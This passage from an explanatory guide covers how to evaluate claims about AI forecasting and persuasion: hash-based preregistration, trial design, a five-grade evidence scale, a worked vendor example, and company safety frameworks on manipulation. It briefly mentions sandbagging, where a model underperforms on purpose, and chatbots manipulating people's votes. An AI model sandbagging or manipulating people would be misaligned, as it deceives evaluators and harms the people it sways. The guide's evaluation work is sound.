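An evaluator can prove that a plan or forecast existed on a certain date, without revealing it, by publishing a *hash*. This is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to make a second file to match a hash from SHA-256, a common method. The procedure is:

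1. Write the forecasts in a file and add a long random string.
2. Compute the hash and publish it somewhere that an outside party dates, such as a public registry or an archived web page.
3. After the outcome, publish the file so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The random string matters because a short forecast is easy to guess. If the file contained only "28 February", a reader could hash every date in the year and see which one matched.

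A hash doesn't show how many other hashes the forecaster published. Someone could forecast an event for each day of a fortnight, post the 14 hashes from different accounts, and later reveal only the forecast that came true. The evaluator should therefore put all the forecasts in one file, or number the hashes and promise in the preregistration to reveal the forecast behind every one. A hash also can't prove that an AI system wrote the forecast, so the file should include the complete prompts and outputs.

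In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used hashes to protect a whole evaluation. Before collecting any data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in a file under version control, which records each change. Software recomputed the file's hash at every change and rejected any mismatch. To correct a flaw, Zhang had to create a new version and flag the difference. The testing program also stopped if the developer's server returned a model version other than the one in the plan.

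Zhang says this makes quiet changes impossible, which is a slight overstatement. A person who controls a repository can usually rewrite its history and set the dates on its entries. Keeping a copy of the first hash outside that person's control lets others detect most such changes.

### A protocol for a prediction claim

Suppose someone claims that a chatbot predicts what governments will do better than traders on betting markets. The preregistration could look like this:

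| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Question source | Every yes-or-no question about a government decision that opens on Polymarket from 1 February and closes within 60 days, until the sample is complete |
| Model | The exact version, settings and search tools, with a rule for what happens if the developer withdraws it |
| Prompt | The full text, the same for every question, with the number of earlier prompts tried |
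| Runs | Five per question, all at noon on the day after the question opens |
| Aggregation | The median of the five probabilities |
| Failed answers | One retry, then the market price |
| Baseline | The market price at noon, which the chatbot does not see |
| Score | The market's average Brier score minus the chatbot's |
| Sample size | 610 questions, or more if many concern the same events |
| Publication | A hash of each day's forecasts that evening, and every file at the end |

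The chatbot might find the market price through its search tools, so the evaluator should block betting sites and check the search logs.

The plan also needs a rule for accepting or rejecting the claim. With the 610 questions calculated earlier for detecting an advantage of 0.017, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.012 on either side of the result. If 0.017 is the smallest advantage worth paying for, the evaluator could accept the claim if the whole interval is above zero and reject it if the whole interval is below 0.017. A measured advantage of 0.003 would give an interval from −0.009 to 0.015, which rules out an advantage worth paying for. A measured advantage of 0.008 would give an interval from −0.004 to 0.020, which is inconclusive. The evaluator should also state in the plan that an interval entirely between zero and 0.017 would mean the chatbot is better than the market,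 but not by enough to matter.

### A protocol for an influence claim

Suppose the company claims that the exercise chatbot adds 1,000 steps a day. The test should recruit the people the company says the chatbot can help, such as adults who do little exercise, and not just its most enthusiastic customers. After they agree to take part, software randomly assigns them to the exercise chatbot or to a similar one that talks about something else, such as cooking. To measure the effect of having any chatbot at all, the company needs a third group without one.

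The main outcome should be behaviour, in this case the average daily steps that participants' phones record in the twelfth week. People's own reports of how much they walked would partly reflect a wish to please the researchers. A follow-up at six months would show whether the effect lasts.

The evaluator should analyse everyone in the group the software assigned them to, including those who gave up on the chatbot after a day. Those who keep using it are probably the most motivated, so counting only them would bring back the selection bias that randomisation removed. The evaluator should also specify in the plan how to handle participants who lose their phones or stop sharing data.

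If we assume that daily steps vary between people with a standard deviation of 3,500, the usual sample-size calculation gives about 190 people per group. A result of 100 extra steps would then have a confidence interval from about −600 to 800. This would show that the company's figure is too high, but not that the chatbot is useless.

An ethics committee should approve the plan before anyone takes part. Participants should know that they will talk to an AI system, what data the evaluator will collect and that they can leave at any time. The evaluator can usually tell them that they will get one of several chatbots without revealing the hypothesis, and explain the rest afterwards. Skipping consent can also keep the evidence from the public, as it did with the Reddit experiment.

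Some claims can't be tested with this kind of trial, since nobody should assign people at random to a chatbot that may cause delusions. The company could instead preregister a comparison between versions with and without a new safeguard, and have independent reviewers assess the study's ethics.

### Fast-changing models and the need to explore

A model may be obsolete before a careful test is finished. This is a real problem for a year-long test, but many tests can be much shorter, and a plan can include a rule for moving to the developer's next model. The evaluator should report the results for each version separately. If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can also keep a copy and test it later. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a similar method in seismology, delayed prospective testing, in which researchers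 isolate a model from data that appeared after the forecast date.

If the developer has withdrawn the model in the original story and nobody kept a copy, no new test can show what it could do. A test of its successor would show only what the successor can do, though that is often more useful to someone deciding what to release or buy now.

Others object that researchers discover many of the most interesting things about AI by playing with it. Vaccaro agrees, and would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory. An evaluator could spend January trying prompts on the chatbot, freeze the best one on the 31st, and run the confirmatory test only on questions that open in February or later. The paper can include the January results, but they can't count as confirmation, because the evaluator used them to choose the prompt.

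A plan can also allow for changes if it states the rule for them in advance. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher commits to giving the model a set amount of extra context if the pilot proves too hard, with accuracy below 20%. If the confirmatory runs show something unexpected, such as a chatbot that is unusually good at predicting resignations, the evaluator should report it as exploratory and preregister a new test on the next fifty or hundred politicians in trouble.

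## Decide how much weight the claim deserves and report it

After checking a claim, an evaluator has to tell other people how much to believe it. Naming the kind of evidence, and concluding only what it can support, is more useful than calling the claim "promising" or "unproven". Readers can't tell from those labels whether anyone saw the failed forecasts or ran a trial.

### A five-grade scale

The scale below is a proposal, not an established standard.

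| Grade | Evidence | What an evaluator can conclude | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undated story | Someone describes a success but has no record from before the outcome | Someone made the claim, and it may be worth checking | "The vendor says its system predicted the vote. We have not seen a forecast from before the result." |
| 2. Dated single case | The original output with outside proof of its date, or the full transcript of one conversation | It happened once | "On 3 May the system gave a strike vote a 90% chance. We don't know what else it forecast." |
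| 3. Complete record | Every attempt, including failures, next to a baseline or comparison group, but collected after the outcomes | How the system did on those cases, with other explanations still possible | "Over all 40 forecasts, the system did no better than the base rate." |
| 4. Prospective scored record or randomised trial | Forecasts and scoring rules that nobody could change after the outcomes, or random assignment | Roughly how large the skill or effect is, for that version, those questions and those people | "Offering this chatbot raised turnout in this union by 3 to 9 points." |
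| 5. Independent replication | A separate team finds a similar result on new cases | A general statement, within the conditions tested | "Chatbots of this kind raise turnout in union ballots." |

The grade measures the strength of the evidence, whether it supports the claim or contradicts it. A good trial that finds no effect is grade 4 evidence against the claim. A badly run trial, such as one where a third of the chatbot group dropped out, should get a lower grade.

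The story about turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi is grade 1 until the founder shows his account statements. Grok's date for the attack on Iran is grade 2. The Reddit experiment gets grade 3 for its comparison of AI with human commenters, but grade 4 for its randomised comparison of three versions of the AI. The claim that a chatbot arguing openly can shift people's views on a policy gets grade 5, because separate teams have found this in Britain and the United States.

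The scale is too strict for existence claims that luck can't explain, such as that a model can write a correct proof.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a vendor sells trade unions a system that forecasts strike votes and a chatbot that answers members' questions about voting. The vendor tells a transport union that the system predicted a vote to strike at a ferry company in May, and that the chatbot raises turnout. Both claims start at grade 1.

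"Foresaw" meant that the system gave the strike vote a 90% chance of passing. The ferry workers' union still has the email, which arrived nine days before the count, so this claim moves up to grade 2. But about 75% of such votes pass, so the result was only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 times as likely under the system's forecast as under the base rate. Given this likelihood ratio, someone who thought the system had a 10% chance of being skilled should raise that to about 12%.

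The evaluator asks the vendor for all its other forecasts. The vendor discloses 40 in total, and several clients confirm that the list includes all the forecasts they received.

| Forecast | Votes | Passed | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 24 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.1 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 7.5 |

The average Brier score is 7.5 / 40 = 0.1875. Someone who always said 75% would have scored 0.75 × 0.25, which is also 0.1875, so the record shows no skill.

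Votes with a 90% forecast passed more often than those with a 60% forecast, which improves the score by 0.0075. The 90% forecasts came true only 80% of the time, which worsens it by the same amount. The vendor could argue that the system has some predictive skill but is overconfident, but the 20-point gap in pass rates could easily be luck. The smaller group has only ten votes, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −14 to 54 points.

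The vendor could also fairly object that nobody knew the 75% figure in advance, but this makes little difference. If the pass rate in earlier years had been 70%, always saying 70% would have scored 0.190, only 0.0025 worse than the system. With only 40 votes, the uncertainty in a comparison like this is at least 0.04 either way, so the system may have a modest skill that the record is too short to reveal.

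For the chatbot, the vendor reports that 68% of members who used it voted, compared with 55% of those who did not. Members who ask a chatbot how to vote probably intended to vote already, so the 13-point gap could be entirely selection. The union preregisters a trial for its next ballot. Software randomly picks 2,000 members to receive a link to the chatbot and 2,000 who don't receive one. Turnout is 57.0% in the first group and 55.5% in the second, a difference of 1.5 points. The standard error is

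√(0.57 × 0.43 / 2,000 + 0.555 × 0.445 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0157, or 1.57 points

so the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 4.6 points. The trial has not established that the chatbot raises turnout, and it has not ruled out a useful effect of three or four points. To detect a true effect of 1.5 points with 80% power, the union would need about 17,000 members in each group.

The trial measured the effect of offering the chatbot, whereas the vendor's 13-point figure comes from comparing users with non-users. If 40% of the members who received the link opened it, and the link had no effect on the rest, the estimated effect on users is 1.5 / 0.4, or about 3.8 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 11.4, which still excludes 13 points. If only 30% opened it, the interval would reach about 15 points and the trial could not exclude the vendor's figure.

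The evaluator could report: "The system gave the May strike vote a 90% chance nine days before the count. The 40 forecasts the vendor disclosed were no more accurate overall than the base rate (grade 3). In a randomised trial, turnout was 1.5 points higher among members offered the chatbot (95% interval −1.6 to 4.6). The trial does not establish an effect, and an effect of 13 points on users is unlikely (grade 4)."

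### How much evidence a decision needs

The union still has to decide whether to buy the chatbot. Suppose it costs £2 per member, or £4,000 for 2,000 members. An effect of 1.5 points would add 30 votes at about £133 each. Even an effect of 4.6 points, the top of the interval, would add 92 votes at about £43 each. If the union can get an extra vote for £40 by telephoning members, it should decline the chatbot, even though the evidence doesn't show whether the chatbot works.

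For a precaution, much weaker evidence can be enough. If *p* is the probability that a dangerous ability exists, *H* the harm that a precaution would then prevent, and *C* its cost, the precaution is worth taking when

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose an employer might use a similar chatbot to talk union members out of voting, which would do £200,000 of harm, and a £5,000 safeguard would prevent this. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of that harm is above 2.5%. At 3%, the union should buy it but should not announce that chatbots can suppress turnout. A further test can also be worthwhile at a low probability if it is cheap and the result could change what people do.

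AI companies sometimes make this distinction explicitly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. That is a weaker claim than saying Astra had them, and people who repeat it should keep the difference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating some models as having crossed a danger threshold because the company could not rule it out, even without direct evidence that they had.

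A company with poor tests can't rule out anything, so a company that says "We cannot rule it out" should also state what result would let it lift the precaution.

A system may fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Doing so is called *elicitation*, and it can involve better prompts, more computing time or extra tools. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's version history that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

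Vendors can abuse this argument, since they can blame any failure on the prompt. How seriously to take it depends on the question. If the union wants to know whether the chatbot works as sold, the vendor should set it up before the trial and accept the result. If a safety evaluator wants to know what a determined manipulator could do with the underlying model, one failed trial is weak evidence of safety, and other teams should try to make the model manipulate more effectively.

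### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks are less definite about persuasion than about weapons or hacking.

OpenAI included persuasion among four tracked risks in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

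In May 2026 OpenAI brought the risk back as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The newer document defines three tiers of danger for hacking, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release for risks such as influence operations.

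OpenAI has a point, because an influence operation also needs accounts, money and an audience, and monitoring can catch a real one. But monitoring only shows the company what its model wrote. A randomised experiment can estimate, before release, what readers would have believed if they hadn't read it.

Google DeepMind runs such experiments. Its researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a non-AI baseline or to one of two kinds of steering by an AI model, "explicit" and "non-explicit" (Google DeepMind, 2026). They then measure attitudes again and test behaviour. They assess both how well manipulation works and how likely the model is to attempt it.

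The results are relevant to a threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a counterfactual world without generative AI. If an early warning test suggests that a model may be close to the threshold, the company investigates further. Before external release, a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards and a *safety case*, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

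The threshold is also exploratory, and it doesn't specify how many points of opinion change would be substantial. The finding that AI out-persuades professional canvassers would not meet it alone, because the threshold also requires severe harm. Someone has to judge whether such a result is close enough to the threshold to act on. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for leaving such judgements mostly to the company.

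Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no threshold for persuading the public. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic does assess manipulation, but under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic, 2026).

For the risks it does include, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model will not cause the harm in question. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research, and redactions would prevent public readers from judging the report's conclusions, Anthropic must get an outside review. In other cases it mostly aims to get one, although the trust that helps oversee the company can demand it.

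Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. They must gather outside information, evaluate the model, work out how harm could happen, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the evaluations can include *uplift studies*, which test how much a model helps people do something. Companies define and justify their own risk tiers.

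Under the code, outside information can include incident databases, so a single anecdote can reasonably prompt a closer look without proving anything. Reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing under the code, so a company can report one before anyone knows the cause.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) criticised the code's language on manipulation as too abstract and wanted it to name concrete threats, such as fake messages that discourage people from voting. Concrete threats would also be easier to test, since an evaluator can design a trial around turnout but not around "strategic distortion of human behaviour".

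The experts who led the drafting of these rules expected them to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies that develop the most advanced models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The union's vendor would almost certainly not be one of them, so the union would itself have to ask for the evidence.

### What to include in a report

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard list of what to publish alongside an AI evaluation. They reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations, and sorted them into five stages. The last column below applies each stage to the invented forecasting claim:

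| Stage | Items in the proposal | For the strike forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Goals, what the test measures, validity, preregistration, ethics | Whether the forecasts beat the base rate |
| Before execution | Protocol, scoring, pilots, baselines, possible contamination | The Brier score, and the pass rate in earlier years |
| Execution | Logs, settings, changes made along the way | The system's version and the time of each forecast |
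| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use, maintenance | Who holds the 40 forecasts, and whether the vendor has since changed the system |
| Reporting and publication | Transparency, how the work was done, replication | Who paid for the evaluation, and whether others can repeat it |

They also built a public tool that collects existing benchmark results and shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The tool shows readers what is missing but gives no marks and sets no pass level. It has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language one for officials. An evaluator could use such a list together with the five grades, because a weak test is still weak evidence even when it is fully reported.

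Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers had supplied none of these settings for those pairs, while the outside parties had supplied 16.6%. No benchmark had a link to a preregistration, but preregistrations may still exist, because the tool draws on existing databases that may not record them.

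Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error, or to different settings. But they are a good reason to name whoever produced a score and to reserve grade 5 for results that a separate team has reproduced.
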